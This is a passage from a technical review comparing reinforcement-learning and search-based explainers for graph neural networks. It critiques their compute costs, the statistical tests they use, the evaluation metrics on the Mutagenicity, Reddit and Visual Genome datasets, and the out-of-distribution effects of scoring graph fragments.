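The scores also vary between papers. Shan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.760 for PGExplainer on Tree-Cycles, while Li and colleagues report 0.574, although both groups took their target models from the same replication study. This difference is three times GFlowExplainer's lead over DEGREE on that dataset.

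GFlowExplainer's advantage in training time is clearer. Li and colleagues report that pre-training RG-Explainer on the mutagenicity dataset took 2,918 seconds, and each later epoch (one pass through the training data) took 28 seconds. GFlowExplainer needs no pre-training and took 12 seconds per epoch. Once trained, RG-Explainer took 9 milliseconds to explain each molecule, and GFlowExplainer took 7.

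GNNExplainer, which needs no advance training, took 16 milliseconds in the same test. RG-Explainer is 7 milliseconds faster per molecule, so it would have to explain about 417,000 molecules to make up for its pre-training time. These figures are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who measured 2.57 seconds for GNNExplainer on the same dataset.

### Search without a policy

*FSX* (Feng, Yang et al., 2026) describes a trade-off among existing explainers. Gradient methods need little computation but often ignore interactions. Game-theoretic methods, such as SubgraphX with its tree search, capture interactions but need a lot of computation. Relaxed masks such as GNNExplainer's usually need less and can respond to interactions, but they rely on edges with fractional weights. Greedy search tests whole edges and needs no training.

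Tian and Srivastava (2026) provide evidence for greedy search in *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs*. Their main application is predicting suicide risk in social networks, and they argue that practitioners should be able to understand the explainer as well as its output. At each step, their method tries every permitted change to the graph and keeps the one that lowers the predicted probability most, until the prediction flips. A public-health worker can follow this procedure easily, whereas a trained policy would add a second network that itself needs explaining.

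The greedy search was tested on molecules in which a benzene ring with a nitro group is the only motif that determines the class. Of the edges it selected, 92.6% belonged to the motif, compared with 66.1% for CF-GNNExplainer, the best of the three mask methods tested. It took 0.079 seconds per molecule, compared with 0.221. However, its explanations averaged 1.19 changes, compared with 7.72 for CF-GNNExplainer. Precision tends to favour short explanations, because the first edge is usually the easiest to get right. Stopping after one or two steps also saves time, but a user who wants 60 edges would lose that advantage. The comparison includes no learned policy, so it supports using greedy search instead of masks but doesn't show whether a policy would do better.

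Tian and Srivastava also give conditions under which greedy search comes close to the best possible result. If the effects of different changes add up, choosing the change with the largest effect at each step is optimal. In most of the 5,000 pairs of sets of changes they sampled, the joint effect was within about 10% of the sum of the separate effects. If every step stays within that limit, their theorem guarantees at least 82% of the best possible effect after two steps and 49% after five. They also give a figure of 69% for five steps, which does not follow from their formula.

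The guarantee requires the limit to hold for every set. Random pairs would rarely include two bonds from the same nitro group, where strong interactions are most likely. The theorem cannot apply to additions in the AND model, where adding either edge alone has no effect but adding both does. Their own method starts from the full graph, so it has difficulty with the OR model instead. If the only permitted change were deleting one of the two edges, the search would stop immediately and return no explanation.

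### When training a policy pays

Training a policy also requires runs of the target model. In RC-Explainer's printed method, each training step tests one new subgraph, so an epoch with $n$ graphs and $K$ steps takes about $nK$ runs. Greedy search needs an average of $m - (K-1)/2$ runs per step. After $E$ epochs, the policy has recovered its training runs once it has explained about

$$N = \frac{E\,n}{m - (K-1)/2}$$

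new graphs. The formula leaves out the policy's own computation, and the repeated completions in RG-Explainer would raise the cost.

With 3,470 training molecules and four-edge explanations, each epoch takes as much computation as greedy search on about 118 molecules. The test set has about 434 molecules, so greedy search could explain all of them with less computation than four epochs. For the Reddit graphs, one epoch takes as much computation as greedy search on only seven graphs, so explaining the roughly 500 test graphs with greedy search would take about the same computation as 71 epochs. Learning a policy is therefore much easier to justify on large graphs, provided there are enough of them to explain.

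The formula does not include the compute needed for each run. A target model that needs more compute per run makes greedy search on a single molecule use more compute, but it increases the compute for training the policy in the same proportion. Such a model increases the savings from a policy only after the policy has explained enough graphs to make up for the compute used in training.

Delayed effects, where an edge has no effect until another is also chosen, are another reason to train a policy. On small graphs, a simpler search can find such pairs. For a molecule with 31 bonds, an explainer can test all 465 pairs, keep the best and add two more bonds greedily, which takes 522 runs. A Reddit graph with 595 edges has 176,715 pairs, so a policy that learns from the final reward could be useful there. RG-Explainer and GFlowExplainer learn this way, but RC-Explainer does not.

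A policy can also shorten a greedy search instead of replacing it. If a policy picked out 100 promising edges in a Reddit graph, greedy search could choose 60 of them in 4,230 runs, an eighth of the original number. The search would measure the effect of every edge it selected in the graph being explained, but it could not recover an important edge that the policy had left out.

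## Do averaging and significance tests make the measured effects more reliable?

RC-Explainer and greedy search both measure an edge's effect in a single graph. *CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such effects are unreliable because small changes elsewhere in the graph can alter them. Like RC-Explainer, its method trains a policy, but it averages each edge's effect over slightly altered copies of the graph and then uses a significance test to decide which edges to keep.

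Yu and colleagues open with a carbon–carbon bond that has an effect of 0.35 in one molecule but an average effect of only 0.03 over variants of that molecule, which they take as a reason to leave the bond out. In an example from Wang and colleagues, 0.35 is the probability of "mutagenic" for a fragment, and the carbon–carbon bond accounts for only 0.04 of it. If Yu and colleagues took their 0.35 from that example, the bond's effect in the single molecule is 0.04, which hardly differs from the average.

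### Averaging over altered copies

CastX's policy starts from the full graph and removes one edge at a time. The method makes copies of the graph by adding and removing edges at random, and Yu and colleagues tried maximums of 1, 10, 20 and 30 copies. To find the effect of removing edge $e$, it runs the target model on each copy $G_i$ with and without that edge:

$$A_i(e) = p(\hat y \mid G_i)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat y \mid G_i \setminus e)}{p(\hat y \mid G_i)}$$

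The reward uses the average of these effects, $\bar A(e)$:

$$R = \bar A(e) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\bar A(e)\big) \pm 1$$

The constant $\lambda$ scales a penalty for effects that vary between copies. The last term is a class term like RC-Explainer's, applied to the graph left after the removal. Removing an edge that supports the prediction makes $\bar A(e)$ negative, so the policy learns to remove edges that matter little. Removing an edge that counts against the class has a positive effect, although Yu and colleagues write that a removal's effect is never positive. The formula favours those removals most.

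Unlike RC-Explainer's printed objective, CastX's objective gives each choice credit for later rewards. It multiplies the log-probability of a choice by

$$\sum_{\omega=0}^{\Omega} \gamma^{\omega} R_{k+\omega}$$

where $R_k$ is the reward at the current step, $\Omega$ is the number of later steps that count, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

Suppose a target model outputs 0.95 if edge $a$ is present or if $b$ and $c$ are both present, and 0.05 otherwise. Removing any one edge from the full graph does not change the output, so every first step earns a reward of 1 (ignoring the variance penalty). If the policy removes $a$, the next removal lowers the probability to 0.05 and earns −3.80. If it removes $b$ and then $c$, it earns 1 twice and is left with $a$, a one-edge explanation. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted return is −2.61 for the first route and 1.95 for the second,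 so the policy can learn to keep $a$. The longest horizon that Yu and colleagues tried was eight steps, so a negative reward ten steps later would still have no influence.

Averaging can also help with interchangeable edges. In the OR model, where either of two edges is enough, removing $a$ has an effect of −1.98 in copies that have lost $b$ and no effect in the others. If 10% of the copies have lost $b$ and all of them still have $a$, the average is −0.20, so the method no longer treats $a$ as irrelevant. The variance penalty also discourages the removal of $a$, because its effect differs between copies.

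### How far the variance falls

Yu and colleagues make two claims about how averaging reduces variance. One is that the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of copies. The other is a formula that allows for correlation between the copies:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the effect in a single graph, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the effects in any two copies. With 20 copies and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525 times the single-graph variance. The table gives this ratio for other cases.

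| Copies | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.910 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.517 | 0.903 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The $1/n$ claim holds only in the zero-correlation column. In the other columns, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, and going from 20 copies to 30 barely reduces it.

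Both claims can be right if they answer different questions. For a fixed original molecule, the random edits to different copies can be independent. The effects are then uncorrelated, and more copies give an ever more precise average *for variants of that molecule*. For molecules in general, the effects are correlated because all the copies share one parent. The floor of $\rho\sigma^2$ is the variation between parents, which can only be averaged down by using more molecules.

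Two runs of the target model, with and without the edge, measure the edge's effect in the original graph exactly, so neither average is a better estimate of it. If removing a bond has an effect of −0.30 in the molecule itself and −0.10 on average over the copies, the −0.30 contains no noise for averaging to remove. The −0.10 measures how much the bond matters, on average, when the rest of the molecule is slightly different.

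The argument for the $1/n$ claim also implies that the average effect of *every* edge approaches zero as the number of copies grows. The target model's output on copy $i$ is modeled as $g(S) + \epsilon_i$, where $S$ is a pattern that all the copies share and $\epsilon_i$ is individual variation with a mean effect of zero. The argument then assumes that changing an edge leaves $g(S)$ unchanged. But if the shared pattern is a nitro group, averaging can identify it only if removing one of its bonds changes $g(S)$.

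### What the copies are copies of

CastX borrows the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) from medical statistics, where it means the average effect of a treatment among people with given characteristics. Medical researchers can sample real people from that group. CastX averages over altered copies generated by a random procedure, so its result depends on that procedure's settings.

Yu and colleagues tried keeping edges with a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 and adding at most one, two or three edges. If the method decides independently whether to keep each edge, both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group survive in 64% or 81% of the copies, respectively. The average effect of removing one of these bonds therefore mixes intact groups with broken ones, in proportions the experimenter chose.

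The copies are also supposed to keep the graph connected and preserve its degree distribution (how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on). The average molecule in the mutagenicity dataset has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, and connecting 30 atoms takes at least 29 bonds. A copy that keeps 80% of the bonds and adds three new ones has about 28, so the typical copy could not stay connected. Preserving the degree distribution does not preserve the chemistry, because a hydrogen atom could gain the bond that a carbon atom lost.

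Yu and colleagues argue that averages match how graph networks learn, since training minimises the average error over many graphs. But those graphs are real molecules from the dataset, whereas they average over randomly edited copies of one molecule. Averaging over real molecules that contain the same bond in a similar setting would fit their argument better.

### The permutation test

After the policy has proposed an explanatory subgraph, CastX tests its edges. It records the target model's score with and without the edge for each copy, then calculates the difference between the two averages. It then pools all the scores, shuffles them many times, splits each shuffle into two equal halves and calculates the difference between their averages. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this difference is at least as large as the original one. CastX keeps the edge if the p-value is below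 0.1 and removes it otherwise.

Unlike RC-Explainer, CastX therefore runs the target model again after the policy has chosen, which could catch a bad choice.

However, the shuffling ignores that the scores come in pairs, two for each copy. Suppose ten copies have scores of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, and removing an edge lowers every score by exactly 0.02. When the scores are pooled, that drop is tiny compared with the differences between copies. The p-value is about 0.8, so CastX would remove the edge even though it affects every copy. A test that swaps the two scores only within each copy gives a p-value of about 0.002, because just 2 of the 1,024 possible arrangements produce a difference as large as the real one.

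The standard remedy for paired data is to shuffle the labels within each participant so that the pairs stay together, as *How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) does. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) explains that the data must be exchangeable, meaning that if there is no effect, rearranging the data leaves its joint distribution unchanged. CastX's pool doesn't meet this requirement, because two scores from one copy resemble each other more than scores from different copies. Yu and colleagues call their test "i.i.d.-agnostic", meaning that it does not need independent and identically distributed data. Permutation tests can tolerate some kinds of dependence, but only if the shuffling preserves that dependence.

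The number of copies also limits how small the p-value can be. With one copy, every split of the two scores gives the same difference, so the p-value is always 1. With three copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, which is not below the threshold. CastX therefore needs at least four copies for its test to keep any edge, but one of the settings Yu and colleagues tried allows only one copy.

### From p-values to decisions

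Yu and colleagues trace the test through five removals from one molecule, when about nine bonds remain. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of copies needed to bring each p-value below 0.1 if the average and spread of the scores stayed the same. These estimates assume that the original test used 20 copies and that the shuffled differences follow a bell curve.

| Bond | Average effect, less the penalty | p-value | Decision | Copies needed to keep the bond |
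|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon–hydrogen | −0.001 | 0.62 | Remove | about 220 |
| Carbon–hydrogen | −0.001 | 0.78 | Remove | about 690 |
| Carbon–carbon | −0.005 | 0.50 | Remove | about 120 |
| Carbon–nitrogen | −0.007 | 0.12 | Remove | 23 |
| Oxygen–nitrogen | −0.06 | 0.076 | Keep and stop | 18 |

With 17 copies, CastX would have removed the oxygen–nitrogen bond as well, and with 23 it would have kept the carbon–nitrogen bond. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues object to significance tests on simulations because anyone who can run a simulation as often as they like can choose the p-value by choosing the number of runs. They add that the null hypothesis of no difference is usually known to be false, because the programmer built the difference in. Similarly, removing an edge from a graph changes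 the messages that the network passes, so an average effect of exactly zero is unlikely unless the network ignores the edge altogether.

The removals depend on a mistaken reading of the test. A high p-value is not evidence that an effect is absent or even small, yet Yu and colleagues describe the first four p-values as strong statistical support for removing the bonds. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists both readings as common errors, since a high p-value often means only that the data cannot distinguish between several possible effects. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* estimates that about 81% of the psychology articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have made the same mistake. In CastX, the mistake determines which edges appear in the explanation, and a test with too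 few copies would remove almost every edge.

For this molecule, the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values. If the probability is close to 1 and the variance penalty is small, removing the carbon–nitrogen bond lowers the probability by about 0.7 percentage points and removing the oxygen–nitrogen bond lowers it by about 6. The p-values of 0.12 and 0.076 make the two bonds look much more alike. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against inferring that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. Here the effects do seem to differ, but the evidence for this is their sizes rather than the significance threshold.

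Testing many edges creates the opposite risk of keeping edges that don't matter. If none of a molecule's 31 bonds had any effect, and the tests were valid and independent, about three bonds would still have p-values below the threshold of 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 96%. CastX's description includes no correction for this. Its pooled shuffling probably reduces false alarms, but only by making real effects harder to detect too.

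Testing a bond on the same copies used to choose it can also bias the results. If the policy chose the bond because removing it changed little in those copies, the p-value would tend to be high. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using separate data for choosing and testing, which is easy here because a computer can generate new copies. The problem is smaller for a molecule outside the training set, because the policy's choice there does not depend on measured effects.

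*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) describes another method, which controls the false-positive rate by adjusting the test itself for how the explainer selected the subgraph. The test compares the average node features inside the selected subgraph with those outside it. A significant result therefore shows that the two parts of the input differ, but not that removing the selected part would change the prediction.

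An equivalence test, which Makin and Orban de Xivry also mention, would suit CastX's purpose better. The user would first choose the smallest effect that matters, such as a change of one percentage point. The method would remove an edge only when the data showed that its average effect was smaller than that. With too few copies, it would then keep edges instead of removing them.

### What averaging adds in practice

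Yu and colleagues also tested a version of CastX that uses the effect in the single graph instead of the average. They measured how often the target model made the same prediction when given only the explanatory subgraph, both across all subgraph sizes and with 20% of the edges.

| Dataset | All sizes, single graph | All sizes, averaged | 20% of edges, single graph | 20% of edges, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
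| Mutagenicity | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Reddit | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Visual Genome | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Averaging improved every result, by 0.02 to 0.04. These scores are for the original graphs, not the altered copies, so they are some evidence that averaging helps the policy choose better edges for individual predictions. Each score is the mean of five runs, but Yu and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so it is hard to tell how much of a 0.02 gain is luck. Averaging also takes more computation. With 20 copies, measuring one removal from scratch takes 40 runs of the target model, compared with two for a single graph.

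The comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the variance penalty, because the penalty has no effect when there is only one graph. Yu and colleagues also credit the permutation test with part of CastX's accuracy, but they don't report results for a version that keeps the averaging and drops the test. The test mainly determines when to stop removing edges, and the stopping point doesn't affect scores at fixed subgraph sizes.

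Another reliability check involved adding 10% more edges at random, or removing 10%. On Visual Genome, CastX's accuracy across all sizes fell by only 1.01%. CastX's training rewards come from graph copies with the same kind of random changes, so this result shows that it can handle changes like those it trained on.

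## How well do these explainers score, and what do the scores measure?

Most of the scores for RC-Explainer come from one set of experiments, in which Wang and colleagues used three measures to compare it with six other explainers on three datasets. CastX reuses the datasets and two of the measures.

### The datasets and target models

| | Mutagenicity | Reddit | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
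| Each graph represents | A molecule | Users in an online community | Objects in a photograph |
| Graphs | 4,337 | 4,999 | 4,443 |
| Classes | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Average nodes | 30.32 | 508.52 | 35.32 |
| Average edges | 30.77 | 594.87 | 18.04 |
| Target model | GIN, 2 layers | k-GNN, 3 layers | APPNP, 2 layers |
| Target model's accuracy | 0.806 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The classes in the Reddit dataset (REDDIT-MULTI-5K) are the topics of question-and-answer communities. The Visual Genome classes are stadium, street, farm, surfing and forest, and each node has visual features from its part of the photograph. A k-GNN passes messages between small groups of nodes. APPNP makes a prediction at each node and then spreads the predictions along the edges.

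The average Visual Genome graph has 35 objects but only 18 edges. Connecting all the objects would take at least 34 edges, so the graph consists of at least 17 separate pieces. Much of the evidence for a scene may therefore lie in the objects themselves, which an explainer that selects edges can credit only indirectly.

The target models for Reddit and Visual Genome misclassify more than a third of the graphs. An explainer can correctly explain a wrong prediction, but the explanation may look absurd to a person, so visual inspection is a poor way to judge explanations on these two datasets.

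### Three measures

The main measure, which Wang and colleagues call predictive accuracy, is a test of sufficiency. It gives the target model only the top-ranked edges and counts how often the model predicts the same class as before:

$$\mathrm{ACC}(\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(S_i^{\mu}) = f(G_i)\big]$$

$S_i^{\mu}$ contains the top fraction $\mu$ of the edges in graph $G_i$, rounded up, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two classes match and 0 otherwise. "Recovery rate" is a clearer name for this measure because it ignores the true labels. At 10%, the subgraph has four bonds for an average molecule but only two edges for a Visual Genome graph. A second figure, the area under the curve, summarises the rates from 10% of the edges to 100%, where every explainer recovers every prediction.

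The second measure, contrastivity, measures how differently an explainer ranks the edges when it explains a different class. It uses Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. The score is the average $|\rho|$ between the ranking for the predicted class and the rankings for other classes, and a lower score is supposed to be better.

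With two classes, taking the absolute value penalises a correct answer. If an explainer ranks bonds by their effect when added alone, its rankings for the two classes are exact opposites, because any bond that raises the probability of "mutagenic" lowers that of "non-mutagenic" by the same amount. The absolute value then gives a score of 1, the worst possible. This probably explains why one of the gradient methods scores 0.975 on the molecules.

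Random rankings, however, score very well. For a graph with $n$ edges, the expected value of $|\rho|$ between two random rankings is about $0.8/\sqrt{n-1}$. At each dataset's average graph size, that gives 0.15 for Mutagenicity, 0.03 for Reddit and 0.19 for Visual Genome.

The third measure, a sanity check, is the same correlation, taken between an explainer's rankings for the trained target model and its rankings for an untrained copy with random weights. A rule that always ranked nitrogen–oxygen bonds first would score 1 and fail, because it ignores what the model has learned. A random ranking would pass here too.

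### RC-Explainer's results

The table gives RC-Explainer's scores from 2022, with the best of the other six explainers in brackets.

| | Mutagenicity | Reddit | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with 10% of edges (higher is better) | 0.986 (CXPlain, 0.868) | 0.472 (PGM-Explainer, 0.300) | 0.976 (Grad-CAM, 0.894) |
| Recovery, all sizes (higher is better) | 0.964 (PGExplainer, 0.899) | 0.521 (CXPlain, 0.439) | 0.901 (Grad-CAM, 0.917) |
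| Contrast between classes (lower is better) | 0.311 (PGExplainer, 0.202) | 0.481 (PGM-Explainer, 0.061) | 0.306 (CXPlain, 0.320) |
| Untrained-model check (lower is better) | 0.248 (GNNExplainer, 0.124) | 0.465 (GNNExplainer, 0.040) | 0.309 (CXPlain, 0.266) |

RC-Explainer's clearest success is its recovery rate with 10% of the edges, where it leads by 8 to 17 percentage points. Each test set has about 430 to 500 graphs, so the random choice of test graphs would typically shift a difference between two explainers by two or three points.

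It does less well on the other two measures, and on Reddit it ranks fourth of the seven explainers on both. A good score on the untrained-model check can mean little. On Reddit, GNNExplainer scores best on that check but worst on contrast (0.945) and has the worst recovery rate with 10% of the edges (0.125).

The comparison has no random-edge baseline, which makes the lower recovery rates hard to interpret. If the target model called every four-bond fragment "non-mutagenic", any explainer's score would equal the share of intact molecules that the model classifies as non-mutagenic. Four of the six other explainers score between 0.56 and 0.61 on the molecules, which may be little better than that share. On Reddit, four of them score below 0.20, the rate that always answering with one class would give if the model's predictions were spread evenly over the five classes.

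On Reddit, RC-Explainer's recovery rate averages 0.47 or 0.49 between 20% and 90% of the edges, depending on how the area under the curve is calculated. That is almost the same as its rate with 10% of the edges, so putting back more of the graph barely helps. The target model may rely on something that only the whole graph has, such as its size, in which case no small set of edges would explain its predictions well.

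On Visual Genome, adding edges lowers the recovery rate from 0.976 with about two edges to an average of about 0.88 with 20% to 90% of the edges. Wang and colleagues argue that such declines support their method, because once it has found the causal edges, the rest can only add noise. But they also describe the effect of the extra edges as negligible, which doesn't fit a fall of this size.

### Where the text and tables disagree

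Several statements in the paper don't match its own tables:

| | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery on Reddit, all sizes | 0.901, "close to the optimal fidelity" | 0.521 |
| Gain over the best rival on Reddit, 10% of edges | 25.51% | 57% (0.472 against 0.300) |
| Molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset | 4,377 | 4,337 |
| Dataset where RC-Explainer is less sensitive to the target model's training | Visual Genome (0.309) | Reddit (0.465) |

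The 0.901 figure is probably a copying error, since it is the Visual Genome result. It matters more than the others because it makes RC-Explainer's weakest result look like one of its strongest. The 25.51% figure understates the gain.

The paper also states that causal explainers generally do better than statistical ones. But on Visual Genome with 10% of the edges, the other two explainers it classes as causal, CXPlain and PGM-Explainer, score lowest of the seven.

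### CastX's comparison

*CastX* repeated the comparison in 2026 with different rivals. The table lists its recovery rates over all sizes, with Wang and colleagues' earlier figures in brackets where they exist.

| Explainer | Mutagenicity | Reddit | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.85 (0.872) | 0.33 (0.429) | 0.80 (0.802) |
| PGExplainer | 0.90 (0.899) | 0.41 (0.412) | 0.76 (0.757) |
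| Gem | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| OrphicX | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| RC-Explainer | 0.91 (0.964) | 0.53 (0.521) | 0.84 (0.901) |
| CiRLExplainer | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| CastX | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

CastX has the highest score on every dataset, but it leads CiRLExplainer by only 0.01 on the first two. Its lead is larger on Visual Genome, where the comparison leaves out Grad-CAM, which scored 0.917 in the earlier experiments, about the same as CastX's 0.92.

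RC-Explainer's score on Visual Genome fell from 0.901 to 0.84. A large change in the data or the target model probably wasn't the reason, because it should have changed PGExplainer's scores too. PGExplainer's score on the same dataset matches the earlier one to two decimal places, as do its other two recovery rates and all three of its contrast scores. Still, Yu and colleagues describe the dataset as 108,000 images, whereas Wang and colleagues used 4,443 graphs from five classes, and the newer paper doesn't state the target model's architecture or accuracy.

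The difference may instead come from how each group trained RC-Explainer, such as the learning rate it used. It is also possible that Yu and colleagues took PGExplainer's scores from the earlier paper and ran only some of the explainers themselves. The table would then mix results from different test sets.

*CastX* may have tuned its settings on the test set, which would make its scores too optimistic. It describes only a training set (80%) and a test set (20%), yet reports a grid search over options that allow 5,832 combinations. Wang and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset for tuning and another 10% for testing. A recovery rate of 0.95 on about 870 molecules has a standard error of 0.007, so picking the highest-scoring of many equally good settings on the test set could by itself produce a lead of 0.01.

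*CastX* reports gains of 10.92% on Mutagenicity and 17.03% on Reddit with 20% of the edges. These figures are close to CastX's lead over the average of its six rivals, which is 10.8 percentage points on Mutagenicity and 16.8 on Reddit. Its lead over the best rival is 3 points on Mutagenicity (0.99 against 0.96) and 1 point on Reddit (0.49 against 0.48).

CastX also has the best contrast scores on Mutagenicity (0.16) and Visual Genome (0.15). The paper presents these scores as evidence that CastX tells classes apart well, but random rankings would score about 0.15 on Mutagenicity and 0.19 on Visual Genome.

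### When the reward is also the test

RC-Explainer's reward and its main score, the recovery rate, measure nearly the same thing. The reward's class term rewards exactly what the recovery rate counts, and its edge-effect term favours edges that make the original class more probable. A policy that has learned to earn high rewards will therefore have a high recovery rate, unless it fails on new graphs.

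CastX's reward has a similar class term. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023), a survey, notes that GFlowExplainer's reward also uses the target model's probability for the label. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer aim to preserve the prediction too, so this overlap is not unique to reinforcement learning. But GNNExplainer optimises fractional edges, which the test replaces with whole ones, while RC-Explainer trains under the same conditions as the test, with whole edges and the rest of the graph removed. None of the measures here tests necessity. CXPlain comes closer to it by measuring what happens when a feature is missing from an otherwise complete input.

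The policy was not trained on the test graphs, and it doesn't try out subgraphs on the target model before choosing one. A recovery rate of 0.986 therefore shows that the policy learned from other molecules how to pick four or so bonds that preserve the prediction in a new one. It also shows that, for nearly every test molecule, a tenth of the bonds is enough for the target model to predict the same class.

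The policy is given the class it has to explain, so it may have picked those bonds because they push the model towards that class, even if the model didn't rely on them when it classified the whole molecule. Given only the nitrogen–carbon bond from the mutagenic molecule discussed earlier, the model assigns "mutagenic" a probability of 0.31, so it classifies that fragment as non-mutagenic. A policy given "non-mutagenic" as the class to explain could therefore recover it with a single bond, even though the model classifies the whole molecule as mutagenic.

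One control would be to use the explainer to find edges that support a class the target model did *not* predict, and count how often those edges produce it. A rate close to 0.98 would mean the original result mainly shows that a few edges can steer the model to either class, while a much lower rate would strengthen the case for RC-Explainer. This would take little extra work, because the contrast measure already requires explanations for the other classes.

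RG-Explainer and GFlowExplainer avoid this circularity because their main scores compare the selected edges with annotated motifs, which the reward does not use. But those scores measure plausibility, and they reflect faithfulness only if the target model uses the motif.

### Independent tests

No independent benchmark appears to report scores that clearly belong to RC-Explainer. Its later results come from researchers proposing competing methods, including Behnam and Wang and, later, Yu and colleagues. The same is true of RG-Explainer, which Li and colleagues retested when they introduced GFlowExplainer.

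Two benchmarks include a method called "RCExplainer", without the hyphen, and cite Bajaj and colleagues' counterfactual explainer of that name. But one of them, *PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024), describes the method as a reinforcement-learning policy that adds edges according to their causal effects. That description fits RC-Explainer, so it is unclear which of the two methods *PowerGraph* tested.

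The dataset represents electrical grids, with power lines as edges, and the target model predicts whether a fault will spread and leave demand unmet. The correct explanation is the set of lines that fail after the initial fault in a physical simulation. GSAT, which trains the network and the edge selection together, did best on two of the four grids. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on failing and non-failing lines, was 0.9 on one and almost 0.8 on the other. No method found the failing lines on the other two grids, where only 154 and 11 graphs were available to explain.

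Varbella and colleagues also removed the selected lines and measured the change in the model's prediction. Gradient-based methods did best overall on this test, although the explanations from two of them contained none of the failing lines. On two grids, removing the failing lines had little effect on the prediction, so an explainer could correctly identify the lines the model relied on and still score badly against the simulation.

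The other benchmark is *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023), which shares two authors with *PowerGraph*. They removed each explainer's top-ranked edges from the training and test graphs, trained the target model further on what remained and measured how far its accuracy fell. They conclude that RCExplainer, PGExplainer, Grad-CAM and two other methods were no better than picking edges at random. But later in the paper they write that RCExplainer and PGExplainer scored well on this test, and criticise only the order in which the two methods rank edges. Even if the RCExplainer they tested was RC-Explainer, these conflicting accounts leave its performance on the benchmark unclear.

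More recent comparisons don't fill the gap. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) names five competing methods, none of which uses reinforcement learning. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), two gradient methods score highest on a measure that favours changing the prediction by altering as few elements as possible. Amara and colleagues, however, found gradient methods no better than random on most of their datasets. In the 2022 experiments, Grad-CAM came close to the bottom on the molecules but beat RC-Explainer over all sizes on Visual Genome.

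## Does removing edges give a fair test of the model?

Recovery rates, RC-Explainer's reward and greedy search all depend on running the target model on only a few edges. A fragment with four of a molecule's 31 bonds is not itself a molecule and is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the importance of the edges.

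A fragment left after removing edges can have an unusual size, its nodes can have unusual numbers of neighbours, and it can break rules that every real graph obeys. Wang and colleagues list this among RC-Explainer's limitations and accept that it could make the estimated edge effects unreliable.

### RC-Explainer's two failure cases

Wang and colleagues give two examples from Visual Genome. When RC-Explainer could keep 10% of the edges in the "surfing" photograph, it chose "surfboard on water", which was almost enough to recover the prediction. With 20%, it added "footprint on sand". For a street scene, it chose "light on road" twice, presumably for different pairs of objects. Wang and colleagues argue that the later edges often accompany these scenes but contribute only noise. They also share no object with the earlier edges, so the fragment becomes out-of-distribution, which "plausibly"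 explains why accuracy drops steeply between 10% and 20%.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The average Visual Genome graph consists of at least 17 separate pieces, so two edges that don't touch are not unusual. A one-edge fragment is also further from the average of 18 edges than a two-edge fragment, yet the model's prediction was better preserved with one edge. RG-Explainer would avoid choosing disconnected edges, but in these graphs it could not reach most of the scene.

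The second edge may count against "surfing" in this model. An experimenter could test this by deleting "footprint on sand" from the full graph. If the probability of "surfing" rose, the edge would count against the class there too. If the probability stayed the same, the model's response to the fragment would be the more likely cause. The paper doesn't report this test.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a stronger example in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*. They used a synthetic dataset called TR3, in which each graph is a random tree with a house, a cycle or a third kind of motif attached. A target model correctly classified one graph as "house". When they gave the model only the house, it assigned "house" a probability of 0.21, but it assigned 0.70 when they gave it a fragment with less of the relevant information. In three other graphs, they varied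 how much of the motif the fragment contained, and the probability stayed at 100% for one graph and 0% for the other two. The model classified many kinds of fragment as "cycle", whatever they contained.

### Completing the fragment

All six authors of the RC-Explainer paper also worked on this one, and the remedy they propose is to rebuild a plausible full graph around the fragment before running the model. They treat the shift from full graphs to fragments as a confounder $D$, which influences both which fragment the explainer selects and what the model predicts. Nobody can measure $D$ directly, so they use Pearl's front-door adjustment, which estimates an effect through an intermediate variable. Here the intermediate variable is the completed graph $G^*$:

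$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid S)\sum_{S'} P(Y \mid G^*, S')\,P(S')$$

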